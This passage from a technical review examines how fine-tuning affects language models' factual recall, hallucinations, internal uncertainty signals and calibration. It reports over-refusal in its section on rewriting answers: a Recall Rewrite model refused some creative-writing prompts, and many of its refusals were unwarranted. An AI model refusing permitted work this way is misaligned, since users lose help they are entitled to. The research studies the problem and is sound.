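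Training a model to state unfamiliar facts therefore need not make it forget facts it already knows. However, the penalty changes which prediction minimizes the loss. With $\lambda = 1$ and no temperature adjustment, the combined loss at one position is lowest halfway between the training answer and the earlier copy's prediction. If the earlier copy gave the birth year in the training answer a probability of 2%, the loss is lowest when the model gives it 51% rather than 100%. (Kaplan and colleagues use a temperature of 0.5, which changes the exact figure.) Self-distillation may therefore also reduce confidence in newly learned facts, but Kaplan and colleagues' results concern accuracy, not calibration.

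The harm is smaller with ordinary instruction data than with a data set in which half the answers are unknown facts. After training on 15,000 examples from Alpaca, a public instruction set, the standard model's accuracy on known facts was 7.4 points below the highest that any run reached, but only 2.6 points below where it had started. The self-distilled model's accuracy ended 3.1 points above its starting point.

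### Facts the model stops retrieving

A model that answers a question wrongly after fine-tuning may still store the correct fact. *Understanding Finetuning for Factual Knowledge Extraction* describes how fine-tuning could leave facts intact but unused. In a transformer, attention determines how much each earlier token contributes to the next prediction. If the question's wording predicts the answer better than the subject's name does, a training step moves attention from the name to the wording. This shift affects every subject asked about in the same kind of question. The paper proves this for a one-layer transformer, in which a separate matrix still holds the facts. Training on weakly stored facts causes the shift, while training on firmly stored ones counteracts it.

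The theory doesn't require new facts. In an experiment on real models, the answers in two training sets were all "USA", "soccer" or "actor", but the questions in one set were about famous subjects and those in the other were about obscure ones. On questions with other answers, the model trained on famous subjects scored 44.5% and the model trained on obscure ones scored 37.4%. Since both had learned the same answers to the same kinds of question, the difference must come from the subjects.

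Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, found a similar shift with invented biographies. They taught a model about some of the people through further pretraining, then fine-tuned it on questions about four attributes, such as university or year of birth. When all the training examples for one attribute concerned people new to the model, its accuracy on that attribute for people it knew fell by more than half. Its attention to the person's name also fell. Training on a few examples about people it knew late in the process restored much of both.

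This recovery is hard to explain if the facts had been erased. Ye, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing the Effects of Supervised Fine-Tuning on Model Knowledge*, likewise report that up to 90% of the parameter updates in SFT add no knowledge, and that undoing them can improve accuracy on factual questions. Kaplan and colleagues accept that interference may impair recall without destroying the fact, so interference may do some of its damage through attention. They differ from Dang and colleagues on what spreads the damage. Dang and colleagues found that it spread between tasks whose questions shared words, while Kaplan and colleagues kept the type of question fixed and found that the spread depended on the subject's name.

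### Rewriting answers to fit what the model knows

Long answers mix known and unfamiliar facts, so classifying whole examples as known or unknown is too coarse. In *Stick to What You Know*, Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026) introduce Recall Rewrite, which classifies individual claims. GPT-5 mini splits each training answer into claims and writes five questions about each factual one. The base model answers every question twice. A claim counts as known if at least two questions get a supporting answer and no more than two get a contradicting one. GPT-5 mini then rewrites the answer without the unknown claims, or replaces it with a refusal if too little is left. For Qwen3-4B-Base, 79% of the factual claims remained.

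Becker and colleagues compared this with three alternatives. FLAME trains the model on its own answers to factual prompts. Evidence Rewrite also starts from the model's own answers but keeps only claims that Wikipedia supports. UNIT-cut removes claims that the model gives low probability. They fine-tuned models on 3,468 conversations and asked each model for biographies of 500 people.

| Training answers | Refusals | Supported claims | Share of claims supported |
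|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4 | 5,061 | 36.0% |
| FLAME | 6 | 5,066 | 34.0% |
| UNIT-cut | 3 | 5,043 | 45.1% |
| Evidence Rewrite | 6 | 3,663 | 42.3% |
| Recall Rewrite | 252 | 2,561 | 56.2% |

FLAME did not help, probably because the model's own answers include its guesses. UNIT-cut raised the share of supported claims while barely reducing their number. Recall Rewrite raised the share further and cut unsupported claims from roughly 9,000 to 2,000, but it also halved the number of supported claims. Its FActScore rose from 34.1 to 76.4, but the measure as used here counts a refusal as fully correct, so 252 refusals alone contribute about 50 points.

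Some of the Recall Rewrite model's extra caution was misplaced. On a set of questions, half of them about things that don't exist, it refused 79% of the unanswerable ones, compared with 51% for standard SFT. However, only 63% of its refusals were warranted, compared with 68% for standard SFT. In a test of following instructions, it refused 30 of 541 prompts, and most of the refused prompts were requests for creative writing.

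A more tightly controlled experiment in the same paper is directly relevant to the habit explanation. Becker and colleagues used the same prompts and the same numbers of answers (1,777) and refusals (302), and varied only whether the base model knew the factual claims in the answers.

| Known share of factual claims in training | Refusals on 500 biographies | Share of claims supported |
|---|---|---|
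| 100% | 214 | 51.8% |
| 50% | 13 | 39.5% |
| 0% | 4 | 39.1% |

The training data for all three models contained the same number of refusals, yet one model refused 214 times and another four times. The blind-guess hypothesis can explain this difference, while interference with stored facts gives no obvious reason for it. When the training answers contain only claims the model knows, most of its examples of how to respond to unfamiliar topics are refusals. Adding unfamiliar claims to the answers teaches the model to answer on those topics too.

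The result comes from one model and one data set, and the answers with fewer known claims also had fewer claims overall. Still, it suggests that interference best explains why a model loses facts it had, and a learned habit why it answers rather than refuses when it never had them. So far, self-distillation has been shown to help only with the loss of known facts.

### What experiments with equal weights imply about weighting

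The SFT runs in these studies weighted tokens equally, so they can't show that equal weighting causes either failure. Equal weighting alone isn't enough to make a model lose known facts, since Kaplan and colleagues' model kept 96% accuracy under the same loss when it trained only on known facts. Xu and colleagues distinguish whether training answers fit the model's knowledge from how the training signal shapes confidence on factual passages. These experiments mostly vary whether the answers fit the model's knowledge.

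Removing an example amounts to giving all its tokens weight 0, so Gekhman and colleagues' filtered runs are a crude weighting experiment. They provide little evidence about smaller reductions. If an unfamiliar question occurs only once, the loss on its answer is still lowest when that answer has probability 1, even at a weight of 0.1. A lower weight mainly slows the learning of that fact relative to the others. It should therefore work much like early stopping applied only to unfamiliar examples, and lose its benefit if training runs long enough.

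Lowering the weight of individual fact tokens is also different from rewriting the answer. With weight 0 on "Lyon" and "1874", the model still learns to write "She was born in", and it must then name a place or year. Recall Rewrite removes the whole claim, including the words that lead up to it. Its effect on refusals is therefore not evidence that knowledge-weighted fine-tuning would have the same effect. Testing that would require training on the same answers, unfamiliar facts included, and changing only the weights.

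## Whether fine-tuning erases a model's internal signs of not knowing

Critics also claim that SFT overrides any uncertainty signals a model has. An uncertainty signal is anything in the model's activations or probabilities that distinguishes what it can recall from what it can't. A model may have such a signal and still write "She was born in Lyon" without hedging, so researchers need ways to measure the signal that don't rely on the model's text.

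### How researchers read an uncertainty signal

The simplest signal is the probability the model assigns to its answer. If it gives its best guess at the painter's birthplace a probability of 0.04, it probably doesn't know. Another signal is disagreement among repeated answers to the same question, which semantic entropy measures after grouping answers that mean the same thing. In *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection*, Li, Dai and Li (2026) found that semantic entropy misses many errors because the model makes the same mistake every time. They fine-tune models to give more varied answers, which makes the wrong ones easier to detect.

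In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) studied two other quantities in Anthropic models with up to 52 billion parameters. P(True) is the probability the model gives to the option "True" when shown one of its own answers. P(IK), short for "I know", is the model's estimate, from the question alone, of the probability that it will answer correctly. For P(IK), they sampled 30 answers to each trivia question and trained an extra output of the model to predict the share that were right.

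AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the usual measure of how well such a score separates the two groups. It is the chance that a random question the model can answer gets a higher score than a random question it can't, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Suppose three answerable questions score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two unanswerable ones score 0.6 and 0.2. Pairing each answerable question with each unanswerable one gives six pairs, and the answerable question scores higher in five of them, so the AUROC is 0.83. Halving every score would change the calibration but not the AUROC, because AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, which ECE doesn't measure.

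On trivia questions held out of training, P(IK), the largest model's predicted probability that it knows the answer, reached an AUROC of 0.864. On LAMBADA, a test of completing passages from stories, it reached only 0.606, but this rose to 0.853 when Kadavath and colleagues added LAMBADA examples to the training set. To check whether P(IK) measured only how hard a question is for any model, they compared two models of similar ability with different pretraining data. Each was somewhat better at predicting its own successes than the other's. Because they trained the whole model along with the extra output that gives P(IK), the results show that a model can learn to predict what it knows, but not that it could already do so before this training.

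A linear probe leaves the model unchanged. It takes a hidden state $h$, the list of numbers that one layer passes on at one token, and computes a score

$$s(h) = \sigma(w \cdot h + b)$$

where the function $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Training adjusts only $w$ and $b$. *Weakly Supervised Distillation of Hallucination Signals into Transformer Representations* (2026) traces the approach through earlier work, including Azaria and Mitchell's finding that hidden states can predict whether a model's output is likely to be false. A successful probe proves that the information is present in a simple form. It doesn't prove that the model uses it, and only changing the hidden states can test that.

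### Features for known and unknown names

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, made such changes in Gemma 2, a family of open Google models. They asked about basketball players, films, cities and songs, and counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right and as unknown if it got them all wrong. They then used sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite a hidden state as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

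$$h \approx \sum_j a_j d_j + b$$

Each direction $d_j$ is a feature, and $a_j$ is its strength. Each feature's score was the share of unknown names on which it was active minus the share of known names on which it was active. The features that best separated known from unknown names were in the middle layers and worked across all four kinds of name. One of these features was active on "Michael Joordan" and another on "Michael Jordan".

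Ferrando and colleagues next added multiples of these directions to the hidden states of the chat version of the 2-billion-parameter model. Strengthening the "unknown" feature made the model refuse almost all of 100 questions about unknown names. Strengthening the "known" feature slightly reduced refusals, and in one example led the model to invent facts about a player who doesn't exist. The additions were about twice as large as the hidden states, so these results are better evidence of what the directions can do than of what they ordinarily do. Refusals fell sharply when Ferrando and colleagues altered the model's weights so that no component could write to the "unknown" direction, which is more informative about its ordinary role. The effects were similar but weaker in a 9-billion-parameter Gemma and in Llama 3.1 8B.

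The dictionary of features came from the base model, yet those features controlled refusals in the chat model. Google had included examples that encourage refusals in Gemma 2's fine-tuning data, and Ferrando and colleagues infer that this training repurposed an existing mechanism. On their account, fine-tuning can connect an uncertainty signal to the words "I don't know".

The connection is incomplete, because the model still leaned towards "yes" when asked whether it was sure it knew an unknown name. Among the questions that an older Gemma chat model did not refuse, another feature partly predicted which answers would be wrong, with an AUROC of 0.73. Some uncertainty was therefore present in the activations but did not stop the model from answering.

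Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes a related mechanism in the company's model, Claude. Claude declines to speculate by default and answers only when something inhibits that default. Features for known names suppress the refusal, according to the summary of the underlying study in *Entity recognition feature steering in Gemma 2 2B*. IBM's *Anthropic's microscope cracks open the AI black box* recounts a test in which Claude at first declined to answer a question about an invented person, Michael Batkin, but artificial signals of familiarity overrode the refusal. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Anthropic's technical account, links some hallucinations to misfires of this circuit, which might occur when Claude recognises a name but lacks the requested fact.

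### Three explanations for missing refusals

A fine-tuned model may answer where it should decline for at least three reasons. Fine-tuning may have erased the model's internal signal that it doesn't know the answer. The signal may survive but no longer control the output. Or the model may never have connected the signal to saying "I don't know", even before fine-tuning. A probe trained on the model before fine-tuning and applied to it afterwards tests the first explanation but can't distinguish between the other two.

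| Observation | Signal erased | Signal disconnected | Signal never connected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old probe after fine-tuning | AUROC falls towards 0.5 | AUROC stays high | AUROC stays high |
| New probe trained after fine-tuning | AUROC also falls | AUROC is high | AUROC is high |
| Refusals before fine-tuning | Follow the signal | Follow the signal | Do not follow the signal |

If the old probe fails but the new one works, fine-tuning has changed how the model represents the information without removing it. A record of the model's behavior before fine-tuning is needed to tell whether fine-tuning stopped the information from affecting that behavior or whether it never did. The answer may well depend on the starting model, since a chat model has usually learned some refusals already and a base model may have learned none.

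### Probes before and after fine-tuning

Shi, Wang and colleagues (2025) provide the main evidence against erasure in *Fine-Tuned LLMs Know They Don't Know*. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a chat model whose earlier training included refusals, on the factual questions in HotpotQA, once with LoRA and once by training all the parameters. The model became much less likely to decline questions it could not answer. The researchers then trained logistic regression probes to separate answerable from unanswerable questions in FalseQA, a dataset built around false premises.

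Probes trained on the fine-tuned model separated the two groups well at every layer. Probes trained on the original model also kept a high AUROC when applied to the fine-tuned model without retraining, and full fine-tuning gave the same result. Shi and colleagues plot the AUROC for each layer and describe it as high but don't quote values, so it may have declined slightly. Near-total erasure, however, would have made both sets of probes fail. The signal remained readable even though refusals had become worse, which is consistent with fine-tuning disconnecting the signal from the model's refusals.

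FalseQA covers only one kind of ignorance. A false premise can show in a question's wording, so probes on FalseQA may detect odd questions more than forgotten facts. If a model has forgotten the answer to an ordinary question such as "Where was she born?", the wording gives no sign of it.

Shi and colleagues also cite the speed of recovery as evidence that the model's awareness of what it knows was still intact. Its honesty scores rose substantially after only 60 parameter updates on data containing "I don't know" answers. Fast recovery is weaker evidence than the probes, because a model can quickly learn to refuse more often without becoming better at choosing when to refuse.

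The table gives benchmark results for the model fine-tuned on HotpotQA, averaged over five question sets. F1 combines the share of unanswerable questions the model refuses with the share of its refusals that are warranted. The refusal gap is the refusal rate on unanswerable questions minus the rate on answerable ones.

| Model | F1 | Refusal gap, in points | HotpotQA accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| After fine-tuning | 52.0 | 31.1 | 30.7% |
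| After refusal training | 70.6 | 33.4 | 27.1% |
| After parameter repair | 72.8 | 42.6 | 30.3% |

Refusal training raised F1 by almost 19 points but the refusal gap by only about 2, so most of the apparent recovery of honesty came from the model refusing more questions in general. A model that refuses every question has an F1 of 66.7 on a set where half the questions are unanswerable, even though its refusal gap is zero.

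### Repairing the connection to refusals

The last row of the table comes from Shi and colleagues' own method, Honesty-Critical Neurons Restoration. It starts by estimating how much each neuron matters for 128 honesty examples and for 128 examples of the new task, using squared gradients of the loss. Each neuron then gets a priority

$$r = s_{\text{honesty}} \log \frac{s_{\text{honesty}}}{s_{\text{task}}}$$

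where $s$ is its importance for each purpose. The method selects the top half of the neurons in each layer, then keeps only those in the 40% of layers where fine-tuning moved the selected neurons most. It resets these neurons, about 20% of the parameters, to their values before fine-tuning. A final correction compensates for the mismatch between the reset neurons and the rest of the network. The procedure takes about four minutes on one graphics processor, against nearly nine for refusal training.

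Shi and colleagues report that the repair recovers 33.25% of the lost honesty across five models and four question-answering data sets. The average refusal gap rose from 31.1 to 42.6 points, which suggests that refusals became better targeted. After fine-tuning on medical questions instead of HotpotQA, the repair raised the gap from 34.6 to 46.2 points.

On FalseQA itself, where the probes had found a clear signal, the repair did not have this effect. F1 rose from 56.5 to 68.3, but the refusal gap shrank from 23.3 to 17.6 points. If half of the questions are unanswerable, these figures imply that the model went from refusing about 50% of unanswerable questions to 89%, and from about 26% of answerable ones to 71%. The repaired model became more cautious but did not make better use of the signal the probes had detected.

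The choice of neurons also matters less than the method's name suggests. When Shi and colleagues reset randomly chosen neurons and kept the final correction, the average refusal gap still rose to 36.3 points, close to half the full gain. The repair also isn't evidence against erasure, because putting back old parameter values could restore a destroyed signal as easily as a disconnected one. The case against erasure therefore depends on the probes.

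### Whether longer training could erase the signal

Other studies report that fine-tuning changes uncertainty signals, sometimes for the better. In *A Single Direction of Truth* (2025), an observer model reads text, and a probe on its hidden states flags statements that the earlier text doesn't support. Fine-tuning Gemma 2 9B for two epochs on 1,000 correct continuations, with no examples of hallucination, raised the probe's F1 from 0.75 to 0.89. The test measures consistency with a supplied text rather than recall.

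*Small Updates, Big Doubts* (2026) comes closer, because it tests, on factual questions, whether fine-tuning makes a model's wrong answers easier to detect. Methods that train few parameters, such as LoRA, shifted the hidden states related to uncertainty. Detectors that use only the model's outputs improved, while linear probes gave less consistent results. A signal can therefore change its form, or become harder for a linear probe to read at some layers, without disappearing.

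Reinforcement learning can also distort confidence reversibly. Kadavath and colleagues found that chat models trained with human feedback looked badly calibrated, but dividing all their logits by 2.5 largely corrected this on three sets of questions. This division can't reorder the options within a question or add knowledge, so the models must have kept the information needed for reasonable calibration. The researchers warned that more intensive training might do damage that no such adjustment could undo.

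The SFT loss somewhat favors keeping the signal, because a model that guesses blindly on unfamiliar questions and recalls the answers to familiar ones has to tell the two apart. The Llama 2 7B model in the multiple-choice experiment behaved this way after SFT, so it must have kept some signal of familiarity.

Very long training might still erase the signal. Once a model has memorised thousands of arbitrary facts, whatever marked their subjects as unknown may fade, and the change might spread to similar names. Applying the old and the new probe after each epoch of Gekhman and colleagues' 50-epoch runs would test this. A fall in AUROC for both probes on questions absent from training would be good evidence of erasure. None of the results above shows such a fall, but none of them traces the signal through a run of that kind.

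None of these probing studies varied the token weights and then repeated the probe. If the signal of not knowing survives fine-tuning with equal weights, there is no need to change the weights to protect it. The weights could still affect whether the model refuses when that signal is present, most likely through the first few tokens of a response.

### Models that never learned to express doubt

Researchers can use base models to test whether the signal leads to expressions of doubt before any fine-tuning. In *Internal Knowledge Without External Expression*, Chen, Lian and colleagues (2026) trained a 318-million-parameter model from scratch on 1.56 billion tokens of Classical Chinese, with no SFT or reinforcement learning.

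The model's perplexity, which is high when the model assigns the text low probability, averaged 31.3 on 92 prompts about real events, 74.7 on 92 about invented events, and 132.8 on 92 that attached an invented action to a real event. Perplexity was highest when real figures appeared in false situations, which suggests that the model had learned which people and events belong together.

Chen and colleagues then counted expressions of doubt, such as the Chinese for "not known" and "never heard of", in 30 to 50 continuations of each prompt. Over seven checkpoints, the perplexity ratio between invented and real events grew from 1.21 to 1.50, while the rate of doubt on unfamiliar topics fluctuated between about 2% and 8% with no upward trend. The model expressed doubt more often on familiar topics (8.3%) than on unfamiliar ones (3.5%). They attribute this to a convention of the old texts, in which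 a minister declares that he is foolish and does not know, then gives a detailed answer. They treat the difference as only suggestive, since the seven checkpoints come from one run.

The evidence that internal knowledge grows is weak, because the checkpoint comparison used only three prompts in each group, too few for even a ratio of 1.50 to be statistically significant. Comparisons across models are stronger evidence. In the GPT-2 family of English models, the ratio rose from 1.70 in the smallest to 2.51 in the largest. Yet none of the eight models tested in three languages expressed significantly more doubt on unfamiliar topics. For example, the largest GPT-2 model continued "The population of Mars is approximately" with "6.6 billion people".

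Perplexity on a prompt is also an indirect measure of not knowing. It measures how improbable the supplied text is to the model, but a question about the painter contains no false statement to measure. The largest model had only 1.56 billion parameters, but Kadavath and colleagues found a related tendency in a 52-billion-parameter base model. That model was well calibrated when choosing among listed answers, but when they replaced one option with "none of the above", it chose that option too rarely, even after five examples.

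These results favour the third explanation for base models, that pretraining produces a signal but doesn't train the model to express it. Chen and colleagues conclude that admitting ignorance requires explicit training, and name reinforcement learning from human feedback as one source. SFT can also provide this training, as the earlier trivia experiment with "I don't know" answers showed. SFT on confident answers therefore fails to link a base model's signal to its answers, and it can weaken the link that already exists in a chat model such as the one Shi and colleagues used.

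### Recall is not the same as truth

Even a model that expressed its internal signal perfectly would still make confident errors. In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) argue that hidden states mainly show whether a model is drawing on stored associations, which may be false. A model that has often seen Barack Obama and Chicago together may draw on that association whether it correctly says he worked in Chicago or wrongly says he was born there.

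The researchers asked Llama 3 8B and a Mistral model to complete 12,293 factual statements. To classify the errors, they blocked attention to the subject's name and measured how much the prediction changed. They called an error "associated" if the change was larger than the average for correct answers, because the model had relied on what it had stored about the subject, and "unassociated" otherwise. Llama gave 3,506 correct answers, 1,406 associated errors and 7,381 unassociated ones.

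| How well each signal separates errors from correct answers in Llama (AUROC) | Unassociated errors | Associated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the subject's hidden state | 0.91 | 0.65 |
| Probe on attention to the subject | 0.92 | 0.58 |
| Probe on the last token's hidden state | 0.93 | 0.69 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.86 | 0.49 |

Cheang and colleagues acknowledge that the attention result partly follows from how the two groups were defined, which also relied on blocked attention. The other probes show the same pattern without measuring attention directly. *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (2026) similarly distinguishes familiarity with a name from the reliability of facts about it, in four Polish models.

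This limits the critics' argument more than it refutes it. They claim that SFT overrides signs that a model cannot recall a fact, so the signal they need is one that tracks recall. An invented birthplace for the minor painter would probably be an unassociated error, which the signal can reveal. Associated errors made up only 16% of Llama's errors overall, but about 29% for the most popular subjects, whom people presumably ask about more often.

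Cheang and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama to refuse. They trained one model on 1,000 unassociated errors relabelled with refusals and 1,000 correct answers. On new questions, it refused 82% of those that had produced unassociated errors but only 28% of those that had produced associated errors. A second model, trained to refuse associated errors, refused only 33% of new questions of that type. The first model also refused 29.5% of the questions that Llama had originally answered correctly, slightly above its rate for associated errors. It had learned to refuse when recall looked weak, and its refusals did not separate false associations from true ones.

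## Whether fine-tuning makes confidence less accurate

A model that answers a question it should decline may still give its answer a low probability, which software could use to flag the answer. This works only if the probabilities match how often the model is right, and studies disagree about whether SFT improves or worsens that match. In theory, log loss should produce calibrated probabilities on data like the training data, yet many fine-tuned models are overconfident. *Towards Objective Fine-tuning* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) reports that ordinary SFT leaves chat models far too confident, and work on label smoothing also finds worse calibration after instruction tuning. But *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* (Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues, 2026) and *Know When You're Wrong* (Xie, Liu and Yao, 2026) find that SFT makes overconfident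 models much better calibrated, and both attribute the overconfidence to reinforcement learning.

### Why log loss should calibrate whole answers

Log loss rewards accurate probabilities for single tokens, and it isn't obvious that this should make the probabilities of whole answers accurate too. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, offer an explanation. They group a model's possible responses by meaning and take the total probability of the most likely answer as its confidence:

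$$c(x) = \sum_{z \in A(x)} p_\theta(z \mid x)$$

where $A(x)$ is the set of responses to question $x$ that express that answer.

Suppose that answers with confidence $c$ are right at a rate $a$. The model could then lower its loss by multiplying the probability of every wording of the answer by $a/c$ and rescaling all other responses to match. The expected saving per question is

$$a \ln\frac{a}{c} + (1-a)\ln\frac{1-a}{1-c}$$

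which is zero only when $a = c$. If answers with confidence 0.7 are right 60% of the time, the saving is 0.023. If the confidence is 0.95, it is 0.56. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is calibrated in this sense exactly when no adjustment of this kind can lower its loss.

The claim that training removes such errors is partly conjecture, because it assumes that training finds any improvement that is easy to learn. To make an answer such as "Canberra" less likely, the model has to adjust its first token, so before writing anything it must be able to predict which answer it will probably give. That is plausible for a capital city but much less so for the result of a long calculation. Small errors may also survive, because a saving of 0.023 is tiny compared with the total loss of 13.63 in the earlier 40-token example.

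Nakkiran and colleagues tested the idea on Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. They trained a small LoRA adapter on each model to predict, from a mathematics question alone, how often the model would give each final answer. Calibration error was low where the adapter predicted these frequencies well and high where it predicted them badly, which happened mainly when the model reasoned step by step before answering.

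### Calibration before and after reinforcement learning

In their main experiment, Nakkiran and colleagues sampled 50 responses to each question and measured the model's confidence as the share that agreed with the most common answer. They ran more than 650 evaluations on two sets of mathematics problems and two sets of factual questions, with models of up to 72 billion parameters. Models that had only been pretrained were well calibrated when they answered directly, whatever their size. The released chat versions were often overconfident.

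Chat models have usually gone through both SFT and some form of reinforcement learning or preference training, so this comparison can't show which stage made calibration worse. Nakkiran and colleagues separate SFT from later training by comparing three versions of Mistral 7B: one with pretraining only, one with SFT as well, and one with SFT followed by Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which trains a model to favour preferred answers over rejected ones. The DPO version was badly miscalibrated, and the other two were better calibrated. The comparison covers a single family of models, and the paper plots the errors without giving their values.

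Miscalibration can also appear without fine-tuning. Pretrained models became underconfident when they reasoned step by step about mathematics. On grade-school problems, the most common answer was almost always right but often made up only a weak plurality of the 50 samples.

Yaldiz and colleagues measured ECE before and after SFT in Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters. They trained each model on 500 examples, either multiple-choice questions from CommonsenseQA or prompts from an OpenAI moderation set that the model had to label as safe or unsafe. They measured confidence as the probability of the single token that stated the model's decision. They compared SFT with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement learning method that samples several responses to a question and rewards the correct ones. The table averages their ECE figures over the three model sizes.

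| Test set | Before | After SFT | After GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | 0.226 | 0.074 | 0.187 |
| OpenBookQA (not used in training) | 0.123 | 0.046 | 0.077 |
| OpenAI moderation | 0.193 | 0.042 | 0.113 |
| XSTest (not used in training) | 0.189 | 0.090 | 0.153 |

SFT reduced ECE on all four sets, including the two the models had not trained on. GRPO also reduced it, but mostly by making the models more accurate. For the smallest model on CommonsenseQA, GRPO raised accuracy by 6.2 points and lowered ECE by 0.055, so the model's confidence hardly changed. SFT raised accuracy by only 1.1 points but lowered ECE by 0.226, so the model's confidence fell.

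Part of this difference may come from reasoning rather than the loss. The GRPO models wrote out their reasoning before deciding, whereas SFT trained the models to give only the decision. Yaldiz and colleagues argue that after a chain of reasoning, the decision token just repeats a conclusion the model has already reached, so its probability is close to 1 whether or not the conclusion is right.

Xie and colleagues found a similar pattern in the chat version of Qwen3 4B on seven tasks. For the four tasks with fixed labels, they measured confidence as the probability of the chosen label divided by the total probability of all allowed labels. For mathematics and trivia, they asked the model whether its own answer was correct, then divided the probability of "Yes" by the total probability of "Yes" and "No".

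| Qwen3 4B, average of seven tasks | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 78.2% | 0.163 | 0.806 |
| After SFT | 82.0% | 0.034 | 0.879 |
| After GRPO | 80.6% | 0.135 | 0.809 |
| After DPO | 81.3% | 0.117 | 0.785 |

Xie and colleagues tested the model on trivia questions without supporting documents and sorted its answers into ten equal groups by confidence. Before SFT, the lowest group had a confidence of 0.000, although 16.5% of its answers were right, and the fifth group had a confidence of 1.000 with 45% right. After SFT, the fifth group had a confidence of 0.46 with 44% right. This made confidence useful for deciding when to look up documents. In a system that did so whenever confidence fell below a threshold, raising the threshold from 0.1 to 0.9 changed the original model's lookup rate only from 25% to 31%, while the fine-tuned model's rate rose from under 2% to over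 80%.

Neither 2026 paper shows directly that reinforcement learning caused the original overconfidence. Xie and colleagues point out that GRPO was already the last training step for Qwen3 models, so both papers started from overconfident models. Further GRPO or DPO lowered ECE a little. The papers show that SFT can correct overconfidence, but the stronger evidence for its source comes from the Mistral comparison and the earlier GPT-4 plots from before and after reinforcement learning.

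### Overconfidence after training on familiar questions

Wang and colleagues also studied chat models but found high ECE after SFT. Their main tables compare only fine-tuned models and omit the models before fine-tuning. They measured confidence as the model's highest output probability. The results below are for Llama 3 8B after ordinary SFT with LoRA, always tested on questions from the same data set as the training questions. The last column is accuracy plus ECE, which equals the average confidence if the model is overconfident in every bin.

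| Data set | Training examples | Accuracy | ECE | Implied confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WinoGrande, small | 580 | 78.0% | 0.205 | 98.5% |
| ARC-Challenge | 1,119 | 81.4% | 0.165 | 97.9% |
| WinoGrande, medium | 2,258 | 84.5% | 0.148 | 99.3% |
| OpenBookQA | 4,452 | 84.8% | 0.112 | 96.0% |
| BoolQ | 8,427 | 90.1% | 0.095 | 99.6% |

The models were close to certain of nearly everything, so ECE was low only where accuracy was high.

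To find the cause, Wang and colleagues sorted questions into known and unknown using Gekhman and colleagues' sampling scheme. They built training sets of equal size with six mixtures of the two, from all unknown to all known. ECE generally rose with the share of known questions. They found the same pattern in Llama 2 13B, Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral 7B, and in Llama 3 8B when they trained all its parameters. After 600 training steps on OpenBookQA, a model trained on known questions averaged more than 85% confidence even on its wrong answers. Its confidence separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.77, compared with 0.85 for a model trained on unknown questions.

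The paper's explanation is that known questions lie close to what the model already predicts, so confidence on them rises quickly, while unknown questions force the model to change its decisions. There is also a simpler reason to expect this result. Suppose a model's top option is right on 80% of all questions, and the model gives it a probability of 0.8. If the training set keeps only the questions on which the top option is right, the log loss is lowest when the model gives that option a probability of 1, which is correctly calibrated for the filtered training set. On an ordinary test set, the top option is still right only 80% of the time, so ECE becomes 0.2.

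The scheme labels a question unknown only if every sampled answer is wrong. A model guessing evenly among four options would get all 16 answers wrong only about 1% of the time, so the model probably has a firm preference for a wrong option on many of the multiple-choice questions labeled unknown. Training on them teaches it that its preferences can be mistaken, which is different from teaching it something it had never encountered. This objection applies less to the medical questions that Wang and colleagues rewrote to have free-form answers, and ECE followed the same pattern on those.

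Removing known questions does not reliably improve calibration. When Wang and colleagues deleted a quarter of them, calibration improved on ARC-Challenge and got worse on OpenBookQA.

### How overfitting raises confidence

A biased selection of questions can cause overconfidence on the first pass through the data. Overfitting causes it through repeated passes, even when the training questions are a fair sample. Suppose a model that chooses between two options has memorised its training answers. It gets all of those right but only 80% of new questions, and it gives its chosen option the same probability on every question.

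| Confidence | Training loss | Loss on new questions | Accuracy on new questions | ECE on new questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.22 | 0.50 | 80% | 0 |
| 0.90 | 0.11 | 0.54 | 80% | 0.10 |
| 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.80 | 80% | 0.18 |

Each increase in confidence lowers the training loss, so training keeps pushing confidence up after accuracy stops improving. On new questions, the rare confident errors add so much to the loss that it rises. Accuracy stays the same, so a developer who tracks only accuracy won't notice. As with unfamiliar facts, lower token weights would only slow this process.

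When Wang and colleagues trained on known OpenBookQA questions, test accuracy levelled off after about 200 steps while confidence kept rising. With unknown questions, accuracy and confidence rose together.

Nakkiran and colleagues use the same mechanism to explain why pretrained language models tend to be calibrated while some image classifiers are badly overconfident. Developers of language models stop training before the loss on held-out text rises, while developers of classifiers often train past that point because they care about the error rate. Fine-tuning a language model on a small set of questions and choosing the version with the best accuracy is closer to how classifiers are trained.

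### Lower uncertainty after instruction tuning

Fine-tuned models also tend to give more uniform responses, which might look like further evidence of overconfidence. In *Fine-Tuned Language Models Exhibit Improved Information Conveyance*, Cheng, Tian and Xu (2026) compared base and fine-tuned models on sentence completion, mathematics, coding and stories. They measured uncertainty by entropy, which is high when a model spreads its probability over many tokens and zero when it is certain of one. The sum of the entropy at each step of a response, averaged over possible responses, is the total uncertainty about both the text and its length. Fine-tuning generally lowered uncertainty per token and per response, though the amount varied greatly between tasks.

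Entropy depends only on the model's own probabilities, while calibration compares those probabilities with what turns out to be true. Lower entropy may even leave the model's confidence in its answer unchanged, because entropy splits into two parts:

$$H(\text{response}) = H(\text{meaning}) + H(\text{wording} \mid \text{meaning})$$

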